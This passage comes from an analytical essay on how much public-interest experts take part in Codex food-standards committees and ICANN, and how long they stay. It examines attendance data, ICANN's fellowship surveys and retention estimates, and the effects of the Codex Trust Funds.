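It's hard to say how much of this was due to the few civil-society experts present. Governments including Norway, Brazil and Switzerland also argued for limits on sugar, and health ministries supplied about a fifth of all delegates. Cambodia, Nepal, Laos and Tanzania, which had each included a civil-society delegate, spoke in favour of banning cross-promotion. Those delegates may have persuaded their governments, or the governments may have invited them because they already agreed with them.

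The labelling committee argued about symbols on the front of food packets. Consumer groups wanted its guidelines to cover warnings such as "high in sugar", which appear in Chile inside a stop-sign shape. They feared that countries with such warnings would otherwise face trade complaints. Food companies and several exporting countries said that warnings were alarmist and discriminated against certain products, and that labels should also mention a food's good points, such as fibre or vitamins. They also asked for exemptions, for example for sports foods.

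Public-interest groups disagreed about putting front-of-pack nutrition labels on baby food. Two groups that promote breastfeeding and support new mothers opposed the labels because a favourable score could serve as an advertisement. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, thought this did not justify exempting all baby food.

Boatwright and colleagues report that twelve countries supported including warnings and fourteen, counting the European Union, did not. The committee left the question open. It required labels to be supported by scientifically valid consumer research, excluded infant formula and a few other products, and left further exemptions to each country. This was a partial success for a consumer group because the text doesn't forbid warning labels, but it gives a country little protection if an exporter complains.

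### The online meeting of 2021

The pandemic provided a rough test of whether travel costs keep people away, because the labelling committee met online in 2021. Boatwright and colleagues found that attendance in national delegations rose by about half for most types of participant, but not for civil-society organisations. If travel costs were the main obstacle, attendance by advocates with little money should have risen the most.

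This is suggestive, but the numbers are tiny. Civil society had an average of two people in all the national delegations combined, so a 50% rise would have meant one extra person. A ministry that never invited consumer advocates to a meeting abroad had no particular reason to invite them to a video call either. Observer organisations would be a better test because they choose their own representatives, but the paper doesn't give a separate before-and-after figure for them.

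The guidelines were also close to completion in 2021, which gave companies a stronger reason to attend. The paper is also inconsistent, because its discussion section says that participation increased for all groups. And it reports that industry's presence in delegations fell by about 150% in 2023, which is impossible because a fall can't exceed 100%. Industry attendance presumably did drop sharply when the committee next met, in which case cheap access matters to companies too.

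ICANN's conference calls show the same pattern over many more sessions. Together, the two cases make it unlikely that free remote access is enough to bring in many more public-interest experts. Travel money may still help people who have the time but can't afford the flight.

Some obstacles to participation have little to do with money. In 2016 the Codex labelling committee first took up front-of-pack labels under the agenda heading "Other Business and Future Work". An international association of consumer food organisations complained that many government nutrition specialists had not attended because nothing on the agenda mentioned nutrition.

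### Which organisations keep coming back

Most of these counts cover one meeting at a time. Silva and colleagues also listed how many of the nutrition committee's eleven sessions each observer organisation attended, which comes closer to measuring retention. Public-interest organisations did better on this measure than we would expect from the theory.

Of the 40 business associations on the list, 17 attended at least seven of the eleven sessions, as did seven of the 12 consumer, rights and humanitarian organisations. The International Baby Food Action Network, which campaigns to protect breastfeeding, attended all eleven. Few public-interest organisations came to this committee, but those that did attended at least as regularly as the business groups.

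The business associations for salt, umami flavouring and wheat gluten each came once, probably because a single item concerned them rather than because they lacked money. A group devoted to infant feeding, by contrast, had good reason to attend throughout a ten-year argument about the subject. Silva and colleagues also warned that they could not trace the funding of some humanitarian and scientific organisations.

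Attendance at the labelling committee followed the opposite pattern. Seven of its 34 industry observers attended all five meetings, but none of the 12 civil-society organisations did. Even the International Baby Food Action Network attended only three. A small organisation that can follow one committee properly may not be able to follow two, whereas a large trade association can send different people to each.

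An organisation can also attend every year while its staff keep changing. Silva and colleagues found five people representing private interests who attended all eleven sessions, three of them from companies that supply ingredients or testing equipment. They did not publish the same analysis for people from public-interest groups, so one can't compare the two groups.

### Why an employer's name is a poor guide

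All these counts classify people by the organisation listed beside their names. This works reasonably well at Codex, but much less well at the IETF, where nobody formally represents an employer.

Suppose a count by employer showed that 80% of the people who write internet standards worked for technology companies (an invented figure). That would not mean that 80% of the work served those companies' interests. The other 20% would not all be public-interest experts either, since some would be consultants with commercial clients.

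People also change jobs without changing what they work on. If an engineer leaves a university for a browser maker and keeps editing the same draft, a count by employer records one fewer academic and one more corporate author, though the text may be no different. An employer count is better evidence of who pays for the work than of whose interests the participants represent. It is most useful for seeing how much of a group's work depends on a few companies.

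Even at Codex, the labels can be misleading. Silva and colleagues found that one member of the Russian delegation represented a business federation in 2016 and the government from 2017 to 2019. A Brazilian delegate appeared under the University of São Paulo in most years, but from 2012 to 2014 attended with the International Life Sciences Institute, which a former Coca-Cola executive founded. The delegate had been a member of the institute since 2012.

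Some delegates are listed without an organisation, as eleven from Vietnam were at the 2019 nutrition meeting. Boatwright and colleagues searched for them online and identified five as industry employees, which brought industry's share of the delegation to 12 out of 21, or 57%. Silva and colleagues put it at 35% for the same delegation. Both teams were careful, and the difference seems to come mostly from the online search.

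ICANN has a related difficulty with consultants and lawyers, who may be acting for clients they don't name. Westlake Governance recommended that working group participants disclose their clients or, if confidentiality prevented this, at least the interest they represented, and that anyone who would do neither be excluded. Such a rule would let researchers count interests directly instead of guessing them from job titles.

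### What head counts miss

Some of the most important work happens where attendance isn't recorded. Russ and colleagues could not see the discussions of the electronic working group that prepared the formula standard, and they assumed that a good deal of bargaining took place in corridors and over meals. They also noted that two of the review's three co-chairs came from New Zealand and France, both major exporters of formula. A co-chair who helps decide what goes into the next draft may have more influence than ten observers, but is still counted as one participant.

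Attending meetings is also different from contributing. Silva and colleagues found that only 11 of the 67 observer organisations sent written comments when the committee asked for them during the formula review, and that the rest only attended meetings. They described all 11 as linked to industry. Their list must be incomplete, because Boatwright and colleagues quote written submissions from both Helen Keller International and the International Baby Food Action Network. The two teams may have counted different kinds of document.

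Companies can influence a committee through people who aren't on its participant list. Several delegations arguing for a higher carbohydrate limit cited a scientific report on the composition of follow-up formula. The report had funding from Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other manufacturers. To answer it, an advocate needed to know the research as well as the procedure.

The argument over formula can also move outside Codex, where a health expert who attended every Codex meeting would miss it. When Thailand proposed a law against the marketing of formula, other countries objected at the World Trade Organization 21 times in 20 months, often citing Codex standards. The final law allowed advertising of products for children over one and cut the maximum prison sentence from three years to one. Russ and colleagues link the changes to those objections, although they can't rule out domestic pressure.

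Attendance totals can stay steady despite high turnover. If two civil-society delegates attend every year, they may be the same two experts, who know the files and the people, or a new pair each time, still learning how the meeting works. Researchers could find out by following named individuals through the participant lists. They could also record who paid for each trip, what the delegates wrote between meetings and where they went when they left.

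## Do fellowships and travel grants produce people who stay?

ICANN has run a fellowship programme since 2007 for people from places and groups that send few participants to its meetings. By 2022 it had supported 813 fellows from 160 countries. Of these, 119 (about 15%) held a position on ICANN's board or elsewhere in its community, according to ICANN (2022). That is a decent result for a programme that mainly pays for flights and hotels. It is much harder to tell how many fellows do sustained work on policy, or how many would have done it without the fellowship.

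### How the Fellowship works

An ICANN fellowship covers attendance at one of the organization's three annual public meetings. People from any region or sector can apply if they are at least 21 and complete an online course. Bodies such as the GNSO and the At-Large committee nominate the members of the selection committee. Each fellow gets a mentor, and training before, during and after the meeting. Under the terms in ICANN (2018), the organization books the flight and hotel and pays up to $500 for expenses. It holds back half of that money until the fellow completes a survey.

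ICANN's fellowship has about 45 places at each meeting, including a few for mentors. It received 378 applications for about 40 places at the first meeting of 2024 (ICANN, 2024).

ICANN's current rules limit each person to three fellowships, and applicants for a second or third must prove that they already take part in one of its communities. Only past fellows can apply for fellowships to the June meeting, called the Policy Forum. The 2026 forum drew 78 eligible applications for 40 places, according to *ICANN announces fellowship recipients for ICANN86 Policy Forum* from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Past fellows who applied therefore had about an even chance of a place, compared with roughly one in nine for applicants in early 2024.

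ICANN also runs NextGen, a smaller programme for young people, some of whom later become fellows. Under a third arrangement, community travel, ICANN gives each part of its community a number of funded places, and the group decides which members will use them. The Fellowship mostly brings people in, while community travel helps groups keep existing members. People who hold other ICANN travel support cannot win a fellowship, so a fellow who joins the non-commercial group, for example, would ideally move on to one of that group's places.

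### Who pays for it

Most of ICANN's income comes from registries and registrars, whose contracts require them to pay fees. The fees depend on how many of these firms hold contracts and how many domain-name transactions they handle, while operators of country-code domains contribute voluntarily, according to ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026), its reply to comments on a draft budget. The compulsory fees amount to an industry levy that can support outside participation.

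ICANN pays for fellowships from its general budget, and a committee chooses the fellows. This has an advantage over sponsorship by a single company, because a registrar that dislikes a fellow's views on privacy can't cancel the fellow's ticket. But the registrar can still ask ICANN to spend less on travel each time ICANN drafts a budget.

### The ten-year survey

In March 2017 ICANN emailed nearly all of its 602 past fellows to ask whether they were still involved. It received 317 replies, a much better response than the 10% who answered a similar survey two years earlier. ICANN's *Fellowship Program 10 Year Survey* (2017) reports that 198 respondents (62%) said they were currently involved in the ICANN community, 118 said they were not, and one didn't answer.

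Because 285 past fellows did not reply, the true share still involved could be anywhere from 33% (198 of 602), if all of them had left, to 80% (483 of 602), if none had. A similar range can be calculated for stricter measures of involvement.

| Measure | Number | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of all 602 | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently involved | 198 | 62% | 33% | 80% |
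| "Active contributor" or higher | 125 | 39% | 21% | 68% |
| Active in working groups | 61 | 19% | 10% | 57% |

The true figure is probably in the lower half of each range, because people who have lost interest in an organisation are less likely to answer its emails. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be involved, the overall figure would be about 48%.

Someone who only reads a mailing list might also reasonably tick the box for "involved". The 125 who rated themselves active contributors or higher include 58 "leaders" and "ambassadors". ICANN defined both categories to include people who used to hold a leadership position, so some of the 58 may have stopped participating years earlier.

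ICANN's accounts of the survey differ on how many respondents had joined a community group. Its report gives 62%, but a table in the same report lists 223 people at or above the level of joining a group, which is 70%. ICANN (2017) used the 70% figure in a blog post. At least 25 people must have placed themselves at that level or above without saying they were currently involved.

The working-group figure is the most useful here because working groups draft policy. Of the 198 who were involved, 61 called themselves active contributors or higher in working groups, and 35 in writing public comments. This fits the prediction that travel money raises attendance more than sustained drafting. The survey doesn't properly test that prediction, though, because it had no salaried participants to compare the fellows with.

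Not all fellows are public-interest experts. ICANN has said that nearly three-quarters came from civil society, academia, governments and intergovernmental bodies. Some respondents worked for ministries and at least one for a domain registry. But among those still involved, almost half were in At-Large and about a fifth in the non-commercial group, so the programme seems to supply people to the parts of ICANN that represent ordinary users.

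### Why the others were not involved

Of the 118 respondents who were not involved, 61% cited a lack of money to attend meetings or other activities, 31% said they were unclear how to join a community, and 28% said they lacked an employer's support for time away. Respondents could choose several reasons.

I would be cautious about the 61%. Working-group calls need no air fare, and only 18% reported trouble taking part remotely. The question also came from ICANN, which hands out travel money. The report's list of answers has no option for people who were too busy, although several respondents wrote in to say they were. One complained of "too many personal commitments", and another was "involved in too many things" to follow a working group.

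Still, travel funding may matter more than one would expect given how little it costs to join a call. People who have met the other members over dinner may find it easier to speak up on a call, and a free trip may persuade an employer to allow a week off.

The survey also gives a hint of how people were funded after their fellowships ran out. ICANN asked whether respondents had applied for one of the fellowships reserved for alumni. Twenty-one gave community travel funding as their reason for not applying, and nine said an employer paid. So 30 of the 317 had clearly found longer-term support. The true number may be higher, because each person chose only one answer and 121 chose "other".

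### The review and the proposed cut

In early 2018 ICANN published a draft budget that halved the Fellowship, from 60 places per meeting to 30. The draft also cut NextGen from 20 places to 15 and funded ten fewer seats for government representatives. Domain Incite, a news site about the domain industry, reported that ICANN spent an average of $3,348 per fellow per meeting, so halving the Fellowship would have saved about $300,000 a year out of a budget of $138 million. In another article, the site noted complaints that the Fellowship gave people "free vacations for little measurable return".

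An unsigned petition, *Stop the ICANN Budget Cuts and Save the Fellowship Program!* (2018), pointed out that the same draft budget raised staff costs by $7.3 million. It argued that most fellows came from developing countries and could not otherwise afford to attend. Support from developing countries was not unanimous, however. *Comments on the Reduction in Number of Fellows and Next Gen* (2018), from NA-NiC, the organisation that runs Namibia's country-code domain, criticised the Fellowship and called for NextGen to be abolished.

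ICANN settled on 45 fellowship places, which its *Final Proposed FY19 Operating Plan and Budget* (2018) presented as an increase from 30 in response to feedback. On a GNSO budget mailing list, Ayden Férdeline objected that the feedback had come from fellows "who had a vested interest in the programme's enlargement". In her reply, also titled *Final Proposed FY19 Operating Plan and Budget*, Austin (2018) pointed out that 45 was still a reduction from 60.

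Férdeline had a point, and it is consistent with Olson's argument. A trip worth more than $3,000 gives a fellow a much stronger personal reason to write to ICANN than any rule about domain names does. But we can't tell whether the programme worked from the fact that fellows wanted to keep it.

ICANN asked its community groups what they thought of the programme, and eight sent official replies. ICANN's *Draft Summary of Findings from the Community Consultation* (June 2018) found the programme good at bringing in newcomers and people from poorly represented regions, but respondents thought it weaker at getting them to work on policy. About half the groups called it effective with room for improvement, and the other half said they couldn't tell because nobody had measured the results.

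Five of the eight groups said that fellows had contributed to their work. Six thought that many fellows misunderstood what ICANN does, and some commenters complained about fellows who were more interested in internet shutdowns, over which ICANN has no authority, than in domain names. More than half said that fellows spent too little time in working sessions, but more than half also admitted having too little time for the fellows, mostly because meetings are so busy. Newcomers will not learn much about drafting policy if the experienced people are all busy elsewhere.

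Commenters also disliked the ways around the limit of three awards. A person could start in NextGen, hold three fellowships, and then return as a coach or to staff a booth, with ICANN paying each time. These routes kept experienced people coming back, though they may sometimes have been abused. The main problem was that ICANN had no good way to distinguish returning fellows who worked on policy all year from those who came mainly for the travel.

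Several proposals would have helped with that. Returning fellows might have had to attend 75% of their working group's calls, link to their posts on its mailing list, and name documents they had helped draft. One person suggested recruiting retired people, who already have skills and time. This is sensible because time is the main thing most volunteers give up, although retired people would do less for the programme's aim of bringing in a new generation.

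Four groups favoured a smaller programme and three opposed one. Supporters of a cut argued that ICANN's volunteers could properly mentor only a few newcomers, which is consistent with how little time they said they had.

### After the redesign

ICANN then changed the programme. Community groups now appoint the mentors as well as the selection committee, fellows do more preparation, and those who want to return must prove they have been active. The NCSG (2018) largely endorsed the plan.

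In October 2021 ICANN surveyed 86 people who had been fellows since the redesign took effect in 2019, and 72 responded. ICANN (2022) reported that 84% were still involved and credited the redesign. The higher response rate makes this figure more reliable than the one from 2017. Assuming the 84% refers to all 72 respondents, about 70% of the 86 were still involved even if everyone who didn't reply had left.

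But the two surveys differed in how long ago respondents had first been fellows. Some respondents in 2017 had held their first fellowship ten years earlier. Those in 2021 had all started theirs little more than two years earlier at most, and some less than a year earlier. We would expect more of the 2021 group to be involved even if the redesign had achieved nothing.

Eight of the fellows in the later survey, about one in ten of the people ICANN contacted, had drafted policy documents or helped lead the work on them as pen-holders or co-rapporteurs. Thirty-one were involved in At-Large and 13 in the GNSO.

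Surprisingly, ICANN found that respondents who had only ever attended online were just as likely to be involved as those who had travelled. If that held up in a larger group, it would suggest that the training, the mentor and being selected matter more than the trip. But the online group was almost a third of 72 respondents, or about 24 people, and for much of this period the pandemic stopped everyone else from travelling to meetings too, so online fellows weren't missing anything that others had.

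### Would they have stayed anyway?

A selection committee tries to choose people who will stay. If it succeeds, its fellows will be more likely to stay involved than the average applicant, whether or not the fellowship helps them. Neither survey accounts for this selection bias.

Some fellows are already involved in ICANN before they arrive. Of the 38 fellows at a meeting in October 2021, 42% reported belonging to at least one ICANN community group (ICANN, 2021). The current rules make prior involvement more common, because returning fellows must already be active. A high rate of involvement among people who have held three fellowships would therefore be partly a result of the entry requirements.

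The bias could also make the programme look worse than it is. Fellows often come from countries where there are few domain businesses and flights to meetings are expensive, and many have employers who see no reason to release them for a week. Compared with European lawyers who attend at a client's expense, fellows would probably leave sooner, although the fellowship may have helped them a great deal.

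One group that replied in 2018 suggested comparing fellows' retention with that of people who entered ICANN by other routes. This would be better than nothing, but it has the problem just described. ICANN also told commenters in 2026 that it does not track who pays for attendees other than its staff, its contractors and the travellers it funds.

The selection committee lists alternates in case a successful applicant declines. Alternates who never get a place would make a fairer comparison group, because they are presumably very similar to the last few people selected. ICANN could follow both groups for five years and count how many join working groups, attend calls and help to draft documents. It would need applicants from several years, since each meeting supplies only a few people near the borderline, but most of the outcomes are already in ICANN's records, so it wouldn't need a survey.

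### The larger travel budget

The Fellowship is a small part of ICANN's travel spending. In the fiscal year ending June 2024, ICANN paid for 518 people from its community groups to fill 769 places at its meetings, according to its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025). ICANN also supports 165 people a year through the Fellowship and NextGen.

Each of the 518 community travellers filled at least one place, which left only 251 places for second and third trips. So at least 267 travellers, just over half, had funding for only one meeting that year, and at most 125 had it for all three.

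Some of the others surely attended at their own expense or online, and a group may rotate its places to be fair to its members. But if a group with two funded places sends the same two people to every meeting, they will get to know the subject and each other. Sending six people once each makes the attendance figures look more diverse, but probably produces less policy.

Every year, community groups argue about this money in their comments on the draft budget. In the round that ended in early 2025, the registrars asked whether ICANN should pay for fewer travellers, and suggested more sponsorship or a small attendance fee. The registries, which also pay into ICANN's budget, stressed that travel funding was important for diverse participation. Government representatives wanted more funded places for themselves and others. At-Large wanted more freedom to pass unused places on to other volunteers,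 but ICANN said it could not reassign them with less than 45 days' notice. ICANN kept the number of places the same and said that any change needed a wider discussion.

A year later the non-commercial group asked how travel support compared with fiscal 2019, the last full year before the pandemic. ICANN replied that there were 15 more funded places. The group also asked ICANN to treat civil-society participation as "core governance infrastructure" and to publish how many funded participants continue from year to year. ICANN pointed to its reports on funded travellers, broken down by group. These list who received money for a meeting, so finding out who stayed would still mean linking them across several years. Another commenter, Michael Palage, proposed holding two public meetings a year instead of three, which would make it cheaper to attend all of them.

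The industry levy has kept ICANN's travel support more stable than most foundations could. The number of funded places rose slightly between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2027, despite a pandemic, rising costs and complaints from some of the firms that pay the levy. The Fellowship was less stable. It lost a quarter of its places in one budget, and nearly lost half.

### Cheaper attendance at the IETF

The IETF gives remote participants unlimited fee waivers without a selection committee. This is simple and fair, and it avoids disputes about favoritism, but a waiver doesn't help someone who can't spare the week to attend.

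The evidence on remote attendance is discouraging, since neither the online Codex meeting of 2021 nor ICANN's conference calls drew many public-interest experts. Remote attendance should in theory work better at the IETF, because its working groups confirm their decisions on mailing lists.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, has also run a fellowship that brought people from countries such as Pakistan, Georgia and Ethiopia to IETF meetings. IETF Journal's *Internet Society Fellowship to the IETF Programme* (2017) describes what some fellows did. Tariq Saraj, from Pakistan, joined discussions in a working group on privacy for domain-name lookups and presented his thesis to its chair. Konstantine Karosanidze, from Georgia, got help from other attendees to install his country's first root server, one of the machines at the top of the domain-name system.

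Both results are worthwhile, but only Saraj's involves writing standards, and joining a discussion is an early step. Karosanidze's trip may have helped Georgian internet users more than a year of comments on drafts would have, but it doesn't count as retention because he could have achieved the same result without returning to the IETF. These anecdotes also don't show how many other fellows did nothing further. The IETF's mailing lists and drafts are public, so a researcher with the names of past fellows could count who was still contributing after one, three and five years.

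### How long would an expert need to stay?

We can estimate how long people stay on average from yearly retention, r. Everyone is active in the first year, a share r in the second, r² in the third, and so on, so the average stay in years is 1 + r + r² + ... = 1/(1 − r). At 50% retention the average stay is two years, and at 80% it is five.

A long policy process, such as the one for ICANN's latest round of new domain endings, can take about six years to reach a final report. The last column below gives the share of initial participants who would still be active six years later.

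| Yearly retention | Average stay | Still active after six years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 2% |
| 75% | 4 years | 18% |
| 80% | 5 years | 26% |
| 90% | 10 years | 53% |

Retention also determines how many people a group has to recruit. To keep five public-interest experts at work, a group must find two or three new ones a year if annual retention is 50%, but only one if it is 80%. Each new person needs a mentor, and at ICANN the mentors are the same overworked volunteers who write policy.

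The 2017 survey allows a very rough estimate of retention. Suppose the same number of fellows started each year for ten years, all of them became involved, and a constant share left each year. For 33% to remain, about 75% would have to stay each year, which implies an average stay of four years. For 80% to remain, about 95% would have to stay each year, which implies an average of 20 years. Both retention rates are too high if ICANN took in more fellows in later years. They also cover involvement of any kind, and fellows probably spend a much shorter time on average actively drafting policy.

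In reality, some people are more likely to leave than others. If half of a group had a 90% chance of continuing each year and the other half had a 10% chance, half the group would leave after the first year, as in the first row of the table. But 27% would still be active after six years, instead of 2%, because nearly all the people likely to leave would have done so early. A fellowship that loses half its people after one meeting could still be a good investment if it finds the committed half and then supports them.

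The limit of three awards makes that second part difficult. Six years of policy work include 18 public meetings, and fellowships can take a person to only three of them. At ICANN's 2018 average, three trips cost about $10,000 and all 18 would cost about $60,000. Neither amount pays for the work between meetings.

ICANN plans to survey its fellows again in fiscal 2027, which ends in June 2027, for the programme's twentieth anniversary. ICANN could calculate retention for the first time if it asks fellows which years they were active and checks their replies against working-group records. Asking only whether they are currently involved would produce another snapshot, with the same range of possible retention rates.

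## What did pooled donor money achieve at Codex?

Between 2004 and 2026, two funds helped poorer countries take part in Codex. Codex's parent agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), ran both with donors' money. The first Codex Trust Fund mainly paid for officials to attend meetings. The second, which began in 2016, paid for work within those countries, such as training and organising national committees. FAO and WHO decided to phase it out in 2026 because they were short of money.

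The funds supported governments, not consumer groups. In 2004 the Commission agreed that applications could come only through each country's contact point, the office that handles its Codex business. The funds could therefore support public-interest expertise only indirectly, since a government might choose to send health officials or public scientists but could also send someone from its trade ministry.

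### Why Codex wanted a fund

Codex members pay for their own travel. In 2002 an evaluation team visited 24 countries and collected questionnaires from 103. It concluded that developing countries could not take part fully, according to FAO's *Summary of the Report of the Evaluation of Codex*. Codex relied on meetings to develop its standards, which was difficult for small economies. Poorer countries attended regional meetings much more often than the full Commission, and some attended only regional meetings.

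These countries also had the most use for the standards. In the questionnaire, 86% of low-income countries called Codex standards very important for protecting their own consumers' health, compared with 42% of high-income countries. According to Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve* (2025), a 2024 survey of 134 members also found that low- and middle-income countries used Codex texts more, while richer ones often treated them as secondary references.

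The evaluators thought more travel was only part of the answer. They also wanted Codex to do more drafting between meetings, through electronic working groups that people could join from home. They warned that extra face-to-face working groups could make it even harder for developing countries to keep up.

### The first fund, 2004–2015

At the Commission's 2003 session, members argued at length about which countries should qualify. Some objected that the World Bank's list did not reflect their real situation, while others wanted the fund to focus on the poorest countries.

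They also disagreed about who should pay. The FAO records that some governments were open to money from charitable foundations that had no conflict of interest, but several non-governmental organisations strongly opposed private money. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, had already warned that companies could use their position as funders to promote their own interests within Codex, in a press release that GMWatch reposted as *Consumers call on WHO not to seek industry funding* (2003). A WHO committee advised against taking any company money until it was clear how much governments would give, and suggested that even then companies should supply only a minor share.

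The consumer groups had good reason to worry, because if a formula company had paid for a delegate's flight to a meeting about formula, nobody could have been sure whose side the delegate was on. But refusing private money left the fund dependent on governments, which were slow to pay. FAO and WHO waited until they had $500,000 before opening the fund in March 2004. At the Commission's session that year, a senior WHO official said the money received was only a quarter of the expected annual contributions. FAO also records that the Commission asked the two agencies to reconsider foundations as a source of money, provided they could avoid conflicts of interest.

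According to FAO, the first fund supported 2,359 participants at Codex meetings over its twelve years, or just under 200 a year. ICANN filled nearly four times that many places for its community travellers in one recent year. FAO gives the number of people trained through the fund as over 1,100 in one place and over 1,200 in another.

We can't learn much about retention from either figure. If FAO counted officials once per meeting, the 2,359 could be a few hundred people who came back regularly. If it counted each person once, few of them may have attended for long. Codex's membership also grew from 169 to 188 during these years, so a rise in total attendance would not have proved the fund was working.

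FAO and WHO had the fund evaluated from June 2014 to February 2015, near the end of its life, to help members decide what should come next, according to WHO (2025). The fund was still running when the evaluation finished, so the evaluation could not cover what happened after the fund closed.

Attendance at the nutrition committee is partial evidence of what the money achieved. Boatwright and colleagues grouped the delegations by national income for 2015 to 2019, starting in the first fund's last year. On average, 68 countries attended each year, of which only four or five were low-income and about 30 were high-income. These proportions stayed much the same, so the end of travel funding did not cause an obvious drop in the low-income countries' share.

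Governments may have started paying for the trips themselves, which would be a success for the fund. Or the fund may have been sending hardly anyone to this committee by 2015, in which case there was little to lose. Many of the countries it helped were also outside the low-income group. Finding out which explanation is right would require matching the list of funded travellers to the participant lists from before and after 2015.

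### The case for spending the money at home

Calls to change the fund's design date from 2004, only months after it opened, when several delegations and observers told the Commission that effective participation meant being able to follow up on Codex work at home. Members generally supported using the money for things other than travel, but they did not want training to become the fund's main purpose.

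Before a delegate can argue for her country's position at a meeting, somebody has to read the drafts, consult the ministries and scientists concerned, and get agreement on a position. Otherwise she may sit through a week of meetings without saying anything useful. She also can't do much between meetings, when electronic working groups rewrite the text.

Many Codex decisions also depend on data. In 2025 Codex stopped work on a limit for aflatoxins (toxins produced by mould) in ready-to-eat peanuts. Christophe Leprêtre, who covers Codex for a law firm's blog, reports that some members were unhappy and that the Commission asked countries to collect measurements that could support a limit later. A country that can't test its peanuts has no measurements to contribute, however many people it sends to the meetings.

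The second fund followed this reasoning. All Codex members agreed to the proposal behind its founding document, WHO's *Codex Trust Fund-2* (2015). Countries applied alone or in groups for up to three years of support. Food Safety News' *Codex Trust Fund applications open for third round* (2018) explains that the money could pay for training members of a national Codex committee, writing its procedures, or persuading politicians to support the work.

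The grants were small. A single country could receive at most $150,000 over three years, and a group of four countries at most $411,095, or about $103,000 each, according to WHO's *How much funding can be applied for?*. The hypothetical expert in the domain-name example cost $150,000 for one year. Salaries are lower in most of the eligible countries, but $50,000 a year still would not pay for many specialists on top of the training.

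FAO and WHO said they needed $3.3 million a year to support every eligible country at least once in twelve years, or almost $40 million in total. In 2018, 105 countries were eligible. Giving each of them one grant of the maximum size would have cost about $16 million, so the agencies must have expected to spend more than half the budget on other things, presumably staff, central training and second grants.

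### What the projects produced

The second fund started 43 projects involving 62 countries, according to FAO's *Codex Trust Fund*. That is about three-fifths as many countries as were eligible in 2018. FAO credits the projects with greater participation by poorer countries, including more proposals for new work and more data, but gives no figures for the increase.

The best-documented success is a standard for large cardamom, a spice that Bhutan, India and Nepal export. The three countries began a joint project in 2019, and Bhutan decided to propose the standard at the project's closing meeting in Thimphu. A Bhutanese official, Dechen Wangmo, chaired the group that drafted it, with India and Nepal as co-chairs. The spices committee agreed on the text in October 2025. The full Commission adopted it in July 2026, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Codex Alimentarius*, a law-firm account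 of the session.

Sending Bhutanese officials to more meetings might not have achieved this. Wangmo says in FAO's *CAC48 / Coming soon* that Bhutan had been a passive participant before the project gave it the knowledge and confidence to propose a standard. But she was speaking as a beneficiary, in an interview that also asked her for a message to donors. The three countries might have worked together on a valuable export without the grant.

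It is also a success for exporters more than for consumers. Wangmo expects the standard to help Bhutanese firms compete abroad, which matters a great deal to a small economy. But an official who promotes her country's spice trade is not a public-interest expert in the sense used here. The Maldives is a better example of a benefit to consumers. FAO reports that the country adopted its first Food Safety Act during its project, and a food law can protect people even if the country's delegates never speak at a Codex meeting.

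The main objection to projects like these is that their results are hard to measure. A donor who funds travel can check that the delegate arrived, but one who funds training has to decide what counts as a result and how long to wait for it. The cardamom standard took about seven years from the start of the project, so a donor who checked after three years would have found nothing adopted.

Evaluators have found ways to deal with part of this problem. The Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF) funds similar work on food safety and on animal and plant health. An external evaluation in 2023 and 2024 looked for its contributions to laws, strategies, official structures and procedures. Outsiders can check whether a new law exists, but it is much harder to tell whether the country would have passed it anyway or whether anyone enforces it.

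Counting how often each country submitted comments or led a working group before and after it received support would test both designs more fairly than measuring attendance. Codex's published comments and participant lists could provide these counts. Countries that applied unsuccessfully could serve as a comparison group, with the same risk of selection bias as at ICANN.

The argument for spending at home is so far stronger than the evidence that it worked. Spending at home and paying for travel also depend on each other more than the debate implies, because a well-prepared official still needs a way to get to the meeting.

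### Why donors give too little

Donors face a collective-action problem of their own. If poorer countries take a full part in Codex, every country that trades food with them can benefit from better standards, whether or not it paid into the fund. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra dollar in the fund brings $3 of benefits, shared equally among 20 rich countries. The group would gain, but the country that gave the dollar would get back only 15 cents in benefits. A finance ministry that considered only its own country's return would leave the other 19 to pay.

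The $500,000 threshold dealt with one version of this problem, because no donor had to worry about paying for a fund too small to open. Once the fund was running, though, each government could again hope that others would cover the rest.

Apart from free-riding, donors have another reason to hesitate, which is that the countries they help may oppose them, as Kenya and Tanzania opposed the United States and the European Union over formula labels. A rich exporter that pays for poorer countries to prepare better arguments may lose more disputes to them.

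These incentives can explain a chronic shortage of money, but not why this fund ran out when it did. At the same time, donors were cutting their support for WHO's scientific advice on food, and in May 2025 the United States and Argentina announced plans to withdraw support from WHO itself. The Codex Trust Fund reported "serious financial constraints", could not start new projects and paused several existing ones, according to Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025).

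The same cuts affected the independent scientists who advise Codex. The joint expert committee on food additives, which also assesses contaminants, relies mostly on extra contributions from government agencies. It limited its October 2025 meeting to arsenic and put off a planned assessment of dioxins. A separate meeting on veterinary drug residues was also postponed. These delays may matter more to consumers than the loss of the trust fund, because Codex committees use the assessments to set safety limits.

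### After the fund

WHO told the Commission in November 2025 that the fund would be phased out in 2026. Members regretted the decision and asked the two agencies to find another way to continue the work. According to FAO's *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*, the Executive Committee had already suggested that members consider how to support eligible countries themselves. Leprêtre's heading calls the closure temporary, but FAO's page now refers to the fund in the past tense.

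Support since the fund closed has been much more piecemeal. FAO gave Codex an extra $500,000 for 2026 and 2027, but says the money will help pay for reactivated committees, faster publication and better digital systems. FAO also reports that contact points in the Arab region met to prepare for the July 2026 Commission, and that Gambia organised an event there to win political support for Codex in Africa. The Arab meetings were the 50th and 51st in their series, so they were not a response to the fund's closure.

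In December 2025 South Korea's food ministry hosted training, together with the fund, for delegates from El Salvador, Guatemala, Kenya, Mali, Timor-Leste and Zambia. A country that runs its own course gets the credit and the contacts, selective incentives that it would have to share with other donors in a pooled fund. South Korea had a use for them because it wanted to host Codex committees. It had just offered to host the one on processed fruit and vegetables, and in July 2026 it lost a secret ballot to host the one on fish. Training from a single donor may therefore be easier to fund, but the donor can choose whom to invite and what to teach.

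The closure is a fairly good test of the prediction that groups dependent on patrons shrink when the patrons leave, because the money ran out during wider cuts at WHO. About 600 delegates from 119 member countries attended the July 2026 Commission, but some of the last projects had only recently finished, and people could join online. The number of comments and proposals from the 62 supported countries over the next few years will be better evidence than attendance. If those countries keep contributing at the same rate without the grants, the second fund will have done what its designers intended.

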